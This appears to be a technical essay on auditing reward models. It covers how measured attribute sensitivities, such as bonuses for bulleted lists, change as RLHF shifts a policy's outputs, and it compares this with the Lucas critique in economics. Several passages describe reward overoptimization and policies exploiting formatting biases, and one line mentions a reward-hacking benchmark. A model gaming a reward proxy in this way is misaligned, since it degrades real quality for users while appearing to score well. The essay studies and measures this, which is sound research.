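# Whether measured reward model sensitivities stay valid under optimization

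## Reward models and the shift that optimization causes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Chatbot developers use these scores to train the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. Training pushes the policy toward responses with high scores. When the scores come from human judgments, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

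Responses can be scored by a reward model, a program or a second language model, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes all three as current practice. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, while a language model can grade open-ended responses against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Reward models trained on preferences remain the most widely applicable of the three, but they need preference labels and can be opaque, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes. People audit reward models because nobody can tell from a network's weights what it responds to. Auditors measure its sensitivity to individual attributes, meaning how much the score rises when a response is longer, more confident or more flattering, or when it contains a bulleted list. They have to measure these sensitivities on a particular collection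 of responses, and training then changes the responses that the reward model scores.

### From pairwise choices to a score

Most reward models start from comparisons because people are better at saying which of two paragraphs they prefer than at scoring a paragraph out of ten. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 choices from labelers comparing two summaries of the same Reddit post. They took a language model that could already summarize, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained the model to give the preferred summary the higher number.

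The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores half a point higher than the other has a 62% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

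The formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every response to one prompt therefore does not change the fit to the data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it does not change the best policy either. A "point" also has no fixed size, because researchers often rescale the scores before using them. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract 6.639 from every score and divide by 2.161. A half-point gap on their scale is therefore 1.08 points on the original one, and corresponds to winning 75% of comparisons rather than the 62% for a half-point gap on the original scale.

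### Training a policy against the score

With the reward model fixed, the developer trains the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures that distance. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over responses that the policy writes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

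*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used a penalty of this kind. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to what the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that the reward model's scores may not mean much for output unlike its training data.

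The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues state as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ back into the objective for one prompt. It becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy affects only the second part, which is at its best, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

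So the optimal policy is a reweighted version of the reference policy. For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses. A is a plain paragraph. B puts the same content in a bulleted list, and the reward model scores it half a point higher than A. C is a long answer with headings, lists and a closing summary. The reference policy rarely writes C, but the reward model scores it one point higher than B.

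| Response | Score | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain paragraph | 0 | 70% | 52% | 29% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| B, same content as a list | 0.5 | 25% | 31% | 29% | 8% | 0.02% |
| C, long, headings and lists | 1.5 | 5% | 17% | 42% | 89% | 99.98% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 2.37 | 2.99 |

As $\beta$ falls, probability moves toward the high-scoring responses, slowly at first and then very fast. Response B scores half a point higher than A throughout, and the odds of B against A grow at every step. But B itself first becomes more common and then nearly disappears, because C outscores B by more than half a point. How often the policy produces a given response depends on every other response available to it.

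Only the ratio of score to $\beta$ matters here. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Real experiments can also use far smaller penalties than those in the table. At $\beta = 0.005$, the value that Wang and colleagues used, a half-point difference in score multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. Actual training does not shift the odds that far; Wang and colleagues found that it levels off short of the optimum.

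### Selecting without training

Best-of-N sampling applies the same pressure with less compute. It draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. No weights change, but the selected responses still follow a new distribution. In the three-response example, best-of-16 returns C 56% of the time, up from 5%.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy is at most

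$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 0.19 nats at N = 2, 1.8 at N = 16 and about 4.5 at N = 256. For several years papers quoted this expression as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outcomes the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The three-response example behaves the same way: at N = 256 the policy returns C almost always, which costs 3.0 nats and not 4.5. For long texts, where any exact response is very improbable and the N samples almost never repeat, the bound is close to the truth.

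Best-of-N applies gentle optimization pressure because its KL divergence from the reference policy grows roughly with the logarithm of N, so each further nat requires almost three times as many samples. It can also only select from what the reference policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step and then samples from the changed policy, so it can move much further from the reference. A KL value from one method is therefore a poor guide to the other. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the score, and some small, targeted changes alter behavior a great deal.

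### Two distributions of responses

The audit distribution is the set of prompts and responses on which an auditor measures the reward model. It might be a public benchmark, a file of old preference data, or fresh samples from the reference policy. The policy-induced distribution consists of prompts and the responses a given policy writes to them, so every checkpoint of a training run has its own. Lamparth and colleagues, who set out these two terms for reward models, stress that a figure for how strongly a score relies on an attribute depends on both the reward model and the distribution, so it can change when the same reward model is measured on other responses.

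The two distributions may differ before training starts, since benchmark responses usually come from other models. Optimization then widens the gap by shifting the policy toward responses that score well. In the table above, 30% of the reference policy's responses contain a list, compared with 97% at $\beta = 0.25$, where an auditor would have trouble finding plain paragraphs for comparison.

Rare responses are a harder problem. Suppose the reference policy writes an odd kind of answer once in 100,000 times, and the reward model scores it three points above everything else. An auditor who draws 5,000 samples has about a 5% chance of seeing even one, and measuring those samples more carefully doesn't improve that chance. Yet at $\beta = 0.25$ the optimal policy writes this kind of answer 62% of the time.

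The best-known measurement of where this pressure leads dates from the GPT-3 generation of models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against those. As optimization continued, the score from the original reward model, called the gold reward, first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed $d(a - b\,d)$ under best-of-N and $d(a - b\log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

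Later, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with rubric scores, while *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a plateau instead of the fall under an ordinary KL penalty. The useful amount of optimization pressure also depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

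Overoptimization differs from overfitting. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that the policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score only approximates the goal. Overoptimization curves track total quality, so they don't show whether an auditor's measurements of a single attribute still hold at the end of the run.

### Half a point for bulleted lists

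Suppose an auditor takes responses from the reference policy, removes the markers from every bulleted list, scores the responses again, and finds that a list added half a point on average. This result would not be unusual. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built 200 pairs of responses that differed only in whether they had a list. A model unaffected by lists would choose the response with the list half the time. One preference model chose it in 93.5% of pairs and another in 68.5%, while a reward model that scores several aspects of quality separately chose it in 50.5%.

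The half point may not hold once training begins, even though nobody changes the reward model during the run. In their forecasting experiments, Wang and colleagues retrained four copies of a reward model to add more for list markers, then measured the increase on two sets of responses. It was 0.75 to 0.92 standard deviations on samples from the starting policy, but only 0.24 to 0.49 on responses from policies that had been through about 600 steps of reinforcement learning. In copies retrained to add more for headings and bold type, the increase hardly differed between the two sets, at 0.61 to 0.83 on the first and 0.60 to 0.74 on the second.

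The policy may well write more lists, but the half point is not enough to predict that it will. Response B in the table had its half point at every value of $\beta$ and still almost disappeared. Lists can also become more common when the reward model barely favors them. Zhang and colleagues ranked a policy's responses for further training with a reward model that chose lists in only 51% of otherwise identical pairs, and the policy then used more lists than before. Presumably lists tended to appear in responses that scored well for other reasons, which comparing those pairs could not have revealed.

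The auditor's report still lists the half point. What can a reader infer from it about the reward model or the policy six hundred steps later?

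## What a measured sensitivity is

The auditor got the half point by deleting list markers from responses and scoring the same responses again. Another auditor might compare responses that have lists with responses that don't, regress scores on a dozen attributes, or count how often a list reverses the reward model's choice between two responses. Each could call the result the reward model's sensitivity to lists, but the results may differ, and a change in the responses affects them differently.

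### Comparing different responses

The obvious method is to label each response as having the attribute ($W=1$) or lacking it ($W=0$), and to subtract one average score from the other:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0].$$

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive estimate. The two averages cover different responses, often to different prompts, so any other difference between the groups also affects the result.

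Suppose a reward model gives one point to any response with property $Z$, such as a correct answer, and ignores property $W$, such as a bulleted list. In one collection, 80% of the responses with $W$ also have $Z$, compared with 20% of those without $W$. The average scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the naive difference is 0.6. In another collection, $W$ and $Z$ are unrelated, and the naive difference is 0. Adding or removing $W$ never changes a score in either collection, so the effect of $W$ is 0 in both. A larger sample from the first collection would make the 0.6 more precise but would not move it toward 0.

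Regression is the usual remedy. Take a list of features $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$, each a number that an auditor can compute for any response. Lamparth and colleagues define the linear reliance of a reward model on these features as

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi R],$$

where the expectations average over the audit distribution. These are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the score. With both $W$ and $Z$ on the list, the coefficient on $W$ is 0 in both collections and the coefficient on $Z$ is 1, which is correct.

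The formula has no intercept, however, so adding a constant to every score can change the coefficients even though it leaves the optimal policy the same. In the 80/20 collection, where half the responses have $W$, adding ten points to every score moves the coefficient on $W$ from 0 to 5.6. Lamparth and colleagues give a centered version that avoids this. Centering doesn't help with missing features, though, because a regression can only adjust for attributes that somebody thought of and could measure. If the auditor leaves $Z$ off the list, the centered coefficient on $W$ is 0.6, the same as the naive difference.

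A measured sensitivity also depends on whether the auditor pools prompts. A pooled correlation includes differences between prompts, which don't affect the optimal policy. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction for length bias, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was larger in size than before. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five had positive ones after the correction. An auditor who looked only at the pooled figure would have concluded that the length bias was almost gone.

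### Changing one response at a time

A causal figure compares two versions of the same response. Write $y(1)$ for the version with the attribute and $y(0)$ for the version without it, with everything else the same. The individual effect is $R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0))$. Reber and colleagues consider three averages of it, with names that come from medical trials:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ATE} &= \mathbb{E}[R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0))],\\
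\text{ATT} &= \mathbb{E}[R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0)) \mid W=1],\\
\text{ATU} &= \mathbb{E}[R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0)) \mid W=0].
\end{aligned}$$

The average treatment effect (ATE) covers all responses. The average effect on the treated (ATT) covers only responses that already have the attribute, so it measures how much reward they would lose without it. The average effect on the untreated (ATU) measures how much reward responses without the attribute would gain from having it.

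Adding and subtracting one term shows how the naive difference relates to these:

$$\text{naive difference} = \text{ATT} + \Big(\mathbb{E}[R(x,y(0)) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R(x,y(0)) \mid W=0]\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the gap that would remain between the two groups if no response had the attribute. In the example above, the ATT is 0 and the bracketed term is 0.6.

The three averages can differ. Consider a reward model that gives one point for $W$ or $Z$ and nothing extra for both. For example, $W$ might be a list and $Z$ a set of headings, either of which makes an answer look organized. Adding $W$ then helps only where $Z$ is missing. In the 80/20 collection, the ATT is 0.2 and the ATU is 0.8. Reber and colleagues found that the ATT and ATU can also differ substantially in real reward models, so an auditor has to say which average they are reporting.

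### Deleting a feature by rule

Nobody has both versions of a response to begin with, so somebody has to write the missing one. For formatting, a short program can do it. Wang and colleagues define the price of feature $k$ as the average drop in score when the program deletes it and keeps every other character:

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - R(x,y^{-k})\big],$$

where $y^{-k}$ is the response after the deletion and $R$ is in standard deviations. A response without the feature has nothing to delete, so a price is a kind of ATT. Dividing by the average number of headings or list markers removed gives a price per unit.

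One of their example responses has four bold phrases and two list items. The bold formatting or the list markers can be deleted without changing the other or the wording, so there is no rewriting error to correct. In their earlier *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues wrote eight such deletion rules, including ones for closing summaries, disclaimers and repeated sentences, and checked each by hand. The method works only for features that a program can cut out, which excludes confidence and flattery because no rule can delete them from a paragraph and leave the rest unchanged.

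Even when a deletion is clean, the measured sensitivity depends on what else the response contains. On 18,537 responses with both kinds of formatting, removing headings and bold type lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, removing list markers lowered it by 0.028, and removing both lowered it by 0.485. Removing list markers therefore had an effect of 0.311 once the headings and bold type were gone, compared with 0.028 while they were still there. Some of that gap may come from the procedure, because the program also joined the lines of a list into one paragraph when it removed both kinds of formatting. But Wang and colleagues interpret the result as substitution, meaning that one more piece of formatting adds little to a response that already has a dozen.

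### Rewriting the rewrite

Sentiment, helpfulness and complexity depend on the whole text, so changing one of them means rewriting the text. Reber and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o do the rewriting, with instructions to change one attribute and nothing else. GPT-4o still made other changes, and in particular it nearly always corrected typos.

Reber and colleagues show the damage with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review began with "It" and was full of misspellings, and the reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. The spelling stayed correct and the score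 stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) does this for every response. Let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be GPT-4o's rewrite of $y$ with the attribute set to $w$. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the estimate for a response that has the attribute is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)),$$

and for a response that lacks it,

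$$R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)).$$

Averaging the first expression over responses with the attribute estimates the ATT, and averaging the second over the rest estimates the ATU. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by group size. None of these calculations use the original response's score.

The proof that the errors cancel is short. Split a response into the attribute $W$, properties $V$ that rewriting never touches, such as the topic, and properties $\xi$ that it may change, such as spelling. The proof needs two assumptions:

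1. The rewriter draws the new $\xi$ from the same distribution whichever way it is changing $W$.
2. The score is a sum, $R = a(W,V) + b(\xi)$, so the value of good spelling does not depend on the attribute or the topic.

For a response with the attribute, a single rewrite then gives, on average,

$$a(1,V) - a(0,V) + \big(b(\xi) - \mathbb{E}[b(\tilde\xi)]\big),$$

where $\tilde\xi$ stands for the properties after rewriting. The bracket is the bias. It is negative when rewriting improves the text. With two rewrites, $\mathbb{E}[b(\tilde\xi)]$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only $a(1,V) - a(0,V)$, the individual effect.

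The single-rewrite bias has the opposite sign for responses without the attribute. In an ATE over equal numbers of responses with and without the attribute, the biases cancel if both groups were equally well written at the start. Otherwise, half the difference between the groups remains. A single rewrite is therefore better than the naive difference, but differences in writing quality between the groups can still bias it.

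Reber and colleagues tested this by deliberately changing the correlations in their data. First, they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. They then replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, since length should barely affect its output, and built eleven collections of about 9,000 reviews. The share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100% across the collections. The naive estimate changed with the correlation, the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward, and RATE's estimate stayed flat. The third test measured the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model, which was presumably positive. The naive estimate grew as helpfulness became more correlated with complexity, while RATE's estimate hardly changed.

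For widely used reward models, naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from the naive method. The correction is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

All three tests changed correlations by resampling or misspelling existing texts. They support the claim that RATE ignores such correlations, but they provide little evidence about the new kinds of text an optimized policy might write. Both assumptions can also fail. A rewriter might add headings when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, and the measured effect of length would then include the effect of headings.

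The additivity assumption matters more than it may seem to. One response in Reber and colleagues' samples asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When GPT-4o was told to make it more positive, it wrote an answer explaining the service, and the rewrite back to negative was still an answer. The score rose by 0.031 from the original to the first rewrite, while comparing the two rewrites put the effect at 0.014. The second comparison is fairer, but it is between two answers, and the original was a question. Its result applies to the original only if sentiment changes the score by the same amount in both, which is what additivity assumes. Wang and colleagues' formatting deletions suggest that real reward models can violate additivity by a wide margin. Reber and colleagues present their two conditions only as enough to show that the approach can work.

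### Counting reversed preferences

Some auditors count reversals instead of points. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a prompt with two responses, $y_+$ and $y_-$, of which the reward model prefers $y_+$. GPT-4o makes $y_+$ worse on one of 15 attributes, such as clarity or harmlessness, to give $y_+'$. The preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the preference reverses:

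$$\text{PFR}_+ = P\big(R(x,y_+') < R(x,y_-)\big).$$

They compute a separate rate for edits that improve $y_-$.

A reversal happens only when the edit lowers the response's score by more than the original gap between the two responses. An edit that lowers the score by half a point reverses a comparison with a gap of 0.3 but not one with a gap of 0.8. A dataset full of close comparisons will therefore give high flip rates for every attribute, even if the edit lowers every response's score by exactly half a point. The edits are also less specific than RATE's, because GPT-4o was told to make the edited response worse than its rival overall, as well as worse on the named attribute.

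Jiang and colleagues sampled 500 comparisons from each of three datasets and kept those on which three small reward models agreed. Two of the models had the same architecture but different training data. Their rankings of the 15 attributes had a rank correlation of 0.71 on one dataset and 0.16 on another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The choice of which response to edit mattered about as much. For a single reward model on a single dataset, the correlation between the ranking from worsening $y_+$ and the ranking from improving $y_-$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.49.

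The method is more convincing as a way of finding specific faults. GPT-4o often made replies such as "What do you mean?" less appropriate by inserting "the hell". Jiang and colleagues collected 110 pairs of original and rude replies and tested five reward models on them. The worst model gave the rude version the higher score in 75% of pairs, and the best did so in 15%.

### Letting a model propose the attributes

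An auditor must name the attribute in advance to compute any of these figures. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest attributes. The language model reads a prompt and two responses that the reward model has scored, then writes short descriptions of behaviors that might explain the difference in scores, such as answering the question before giving any background.

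He et al. first trained the explainer on 4,825 examples labeled by GPT-4o. They then sampled explanations for another 4,000 response pairs and tested each explanation with two edits. An editing model added the behavior it described to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score, and removed the behavior from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Explanations that passed both tests became positive examples, and the rest became negative examples. A second round of training taught the explainer to prefer the positive examples.

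On 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair, a 4-billion-parameter explainer's explanations of one reward model passed both tests 48% of the time, up from 32% before the second round of training. GPT-4o's explanations passed 36% of the time without any training for the task, and Jiang and colleagues' fixed list of attributes passed 21%. Across three reward models and three explainers, the final pass rate was between 38% and 48%, so most explanations failed at least one test.

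Passing requires only that the score move in the right direction, by any amount. For one pair of responses about how many legs a MacBook has, adding a clarification of the context raised the worse response's score by 5.6 points, while removing it from the better response lowered that score by only 0.3. The worse response had said that a MacBook has four legs, so the added clarification may well have corrected the answer too. Both edits are also single rewrites, so they have the bias that RATE removes. Requiring success in both directions gives some protection, because an editor that polished every text would tend to fail the removal test.

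He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. For one model, they identified six suspicious behaviors, such as repeating the user's details back and adding precise confidence ranges, and retrained it on examples where the worse response showed these behaviors. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so the targeted examples account for perhaps 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

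### What can change each figure

Each of these averages depends on both the reward model and the distribution of responses. The table compares the two simple reward models from earlier on different collections of responses. In every collection, half the responses have $W$, and the regression coefficient comes from a regression on centered data that includes both $W$ and $Z$.

| Reward model | Responses | Naive difference | Coefficient on W | ATT | ATU | ATE |
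|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for Z | Z in 80% with W, 20% without | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One point for Z | Z in 50%, unrelated to W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One point for W or Z | Z in 80% with W, 20% without | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| One point for W or Z | Z in 50%, unrelated to W | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One point for W or Z | Z in 90%, unrelated to W | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

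The naive difference is the most fragile. It can change whenever the attribute's correlation with something else that affects the score changes, even if the attribute itself has no effect. Correlations with the other features on its list do not affect linear reliance, provided the score is a weighted sum of those features, but anything missing from the list still can. The flip rate changes whenever the gaps between the compared responses change.

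Average causal effects are more stable. The ATE, ATT and ATU change only if the effect of adding $W$ differs between responses and the mix of responses also changes. The ATT, and with it the price, also depends on which responses have the attribute, which is why the ATT rises from 0.2 to 0.5 between the third and fourth rows while the ATE stays the same.

Only the individual effect doesn't depend on the distribution. A frozen reward model always gives a text the same score, so the difference between two particular texts' scores can't change. But a policy in training writes new texts, and an auditor needs an average to say anything about them. If the deletion results are right, list markers add about ten times as much to the score of a response without headings as to one with them. A policy that learns to put headings on everything would then lower the average effect of list markers without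 any change to the reward model.

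## The Lucas critique and structural estimation

Economists argued about figures of this kind in the 1970s. Forecasters had fitted large systems of equations to postwar data and were using them to simulate the effects of changes in taxes, government spending or monetary policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) made the argument now called the Lucas critique, that these simulations could in principle provide no useful information about the effects of a new policy, however well the equations fitted, because people would behave differently under it. "Policy" here means what a government or central bank does. A policy rule describes how the government or central bank sets taxes or interest rates as conditions change, and a regime is a period under one rule.

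### The argument

The models that Lucas criticized had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, including consumption, investment and prices. The government sets some of the variables in $x_t$, such as tax rates, and $\varepsilon_t$ stands for random shocks. Economists estimated the coefficients $\theta$ from past data. To compare two policies, they put two future paths of $x$ through the equations with the same $\theta$. The comparison is valid only if $\theta$ stays the same whichever path the government chooses.

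Lucas gave three reasons to doubt that it does:

1. The equations summarize decisions by households and firms, such as how much to save or whether to buy a machine. The coefficients $\theta$ therefore describe decision rules.
2. The best decision depends on what the household or firm expects to happen later.
3. Those expectations depend on the policy rule, because incomes, prices and taxes follow different patterns under different rules, and people learn the patterns.

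It follows that $\theta$ depends on the rule. Lucas wrote the rule as $x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t)$, with parameters $\lambda$ and random disturbances $\eta_t$, and the economy as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t).$$

A change in $\lambda$ changes both the path of $x$ and $\theta$, but the old simulations included only the change in the path of $x$. Data from a single regime give $\theta$ at one value of $\lambda$ and contain no information about its value under other policies. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

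Taken literally, that claim is too strong, since $\theta(\lambda)$ could be nearly flat over the range that matters. The third step is also weaker than the other two, because Lucas allowed for people taking time to understand a new rule. If a government changes policy without explaining it, people learn slowly, and the coefficients drift in ways nobody can forecast. Lucas therefore thought economists could predict the effects only of rules that people understand.

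Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. But forecasters kept refitting their equations, shifted the intercepts to match recent errors, and mostly ignored data from before 1947, even though that data would have been useful if $\theta$ were fixed. If $\theta$ changes over time, frequent refitting can keep the next forecast accurate, but that accuracy doesn't show what would happen under a different rule.

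### A consumer under two regimes

Consumption is the easiest case to work through. Suppose people spend each year the constant amount that their expected future income would support. With interest rate $r$, and with consumption $c_t$ and income $y_t$ measured as deviations from their long-run averages,

$$c_t = \frac{r}{1+r}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}_t[y_{t+i}]}{(1+r)^i}.$$

Let a fraction $\rho$ of any rise in income survive into the next year, so that $\mathbb{E}_t[y_{t+i}] = \rho^i y_t$. The sum is then a geometric series, and

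$$c_t = \frac{r}{1+r-\rho}\,y_t.$$

At $r = 0.05$ the coefficient on income is:

| Persistence of income, ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of consumption to income | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An economist who regresses consumption on income while $\rho$ is 0.5 gets a coefficient of 0.09 and an excellent fit. Then a reform makes changes in income last longer, and $\rho$ rises to 0.95. The old regression implies that someone who earns an extra $1,000 will spend $91 of it, but they will actually spend $500, even though their preferences and the interest rate have not changed. More data from the first regime would only have made the estimate of 0.09 more precise.

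The original equation, with expected future income on the right-hand side, holds in both regimes. Only the relationship between current income and consumption changes. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, therefore treats the critique as an omitted-variable problem. Leaving out people's expectations makes a coefficient look unstable, much as leaving $Z$ off the list of features distorted the coefficient on $W$.

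The theory also lets us forecast the regression coefficient in the second regime from data on the first. In the first regime, the income data give $\rho = 0.5$ and the consumption data give a coefficient of $b = 0.09$, so the interest rate is $r = b(1-\rho)/(1-b) = 0.05$. Putting this $r$ and the new $\rho$ into the formula gives a forecast coefficient of 0.5. The forecast requires no observations of the second regime, provided the theory of consumption is right.

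Lucas used a slightly richer version, in which people can't tell lasting changes in income from passing ones and forecast with a weighted average of past incomes. Suppose each year's weight is 0.8 times that of the year after it, and the government announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income. People who believe the announcement spend the whole supplement from the first year. The old equation doesn't distinguish the supplement from any other rise in income, which might not last, so it predicts that they will spend 24% of it in the first year and 90% in the tenth. This error fades over time, but Lucas showed that it never fades if the supplement grows exponentially. If the supplements are random and average zero, the old equation predicts average consumption correctly but not its variance.

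### Tax credits and inflation

The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for buying equipment would raise investment, implicitly assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. Governments usually offer such credits temporarily, to get through a recession, which gives firms a reason to buy before the credit ends. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, switching it on raised the desired stock of equipment by about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce the ratio somewhat.

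The most contentious case was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output and employment to be high when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller takes part of the rise for stronger demand for their own goods and produces more. If average inflation is $m$, output is

$$y_t = \gamma\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{inflation}_t - m) + \text{trend},$$

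where $\gamma$ is how strongly sellers respond to a better price, $\tau^2$ is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of unexpected changes in that level.

While $m$ and $\sigma^2$ stay constant, a regression of output on inflation shows a stable trade-off. If a government tries to exploit it by permanently raising inflation, $m$ rises too and output stays where it was. If the government also makes inflation more erratic, the slope falls. The share of any surprise that sellers attribute to their own market drops from half when $\sigma^2 = \tau^2$ to a fifth when $\sigma^2 = 4\tau^2$.

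### Autonomy

Lucas acknowledged that earlier economists had anticipated most of this. Ragnar Frisch wrote about the "autonomy" of economic relations in a 1938 memorandum on Jan Tinbergen's business-cycle statistics, and Trygve Haavelmo developed the idea. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, explained it with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can fit an accurate relation between the gas pedal's position and the car's top speed, and can use it to drive. But a change in any working part of the car can break that relation, though the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo said that the pedal relation has very little autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time.

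More formally, a relation is autonomous with respect to the subset of an economy's plausible structures in which it holds, and the larger that subset is, the more autonomous the relation. A relation with little autonomy can still last for decades if nothing happens that would break it.

Haavelmo also explained why fitted equations tend to be too simple. A factor's potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, and its factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular dataset comes from it. A factor that barely moved during the sample can have a large potential influence and almost no factual influence. Dropping that factor barely worsens the fit, but the simpler equation fails as soon as the factor moves.

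Haavelmo thought that logic could not settle which relations are autonomous, and that finding one takes knowledge of the world and is "an art". *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l’analyse econometrique*, the record of a study week on econometrics, describes a related sense of the word that Tjalling Koopmans used, in which a relation is autonomous if one can take it out of one model and insert it in another.

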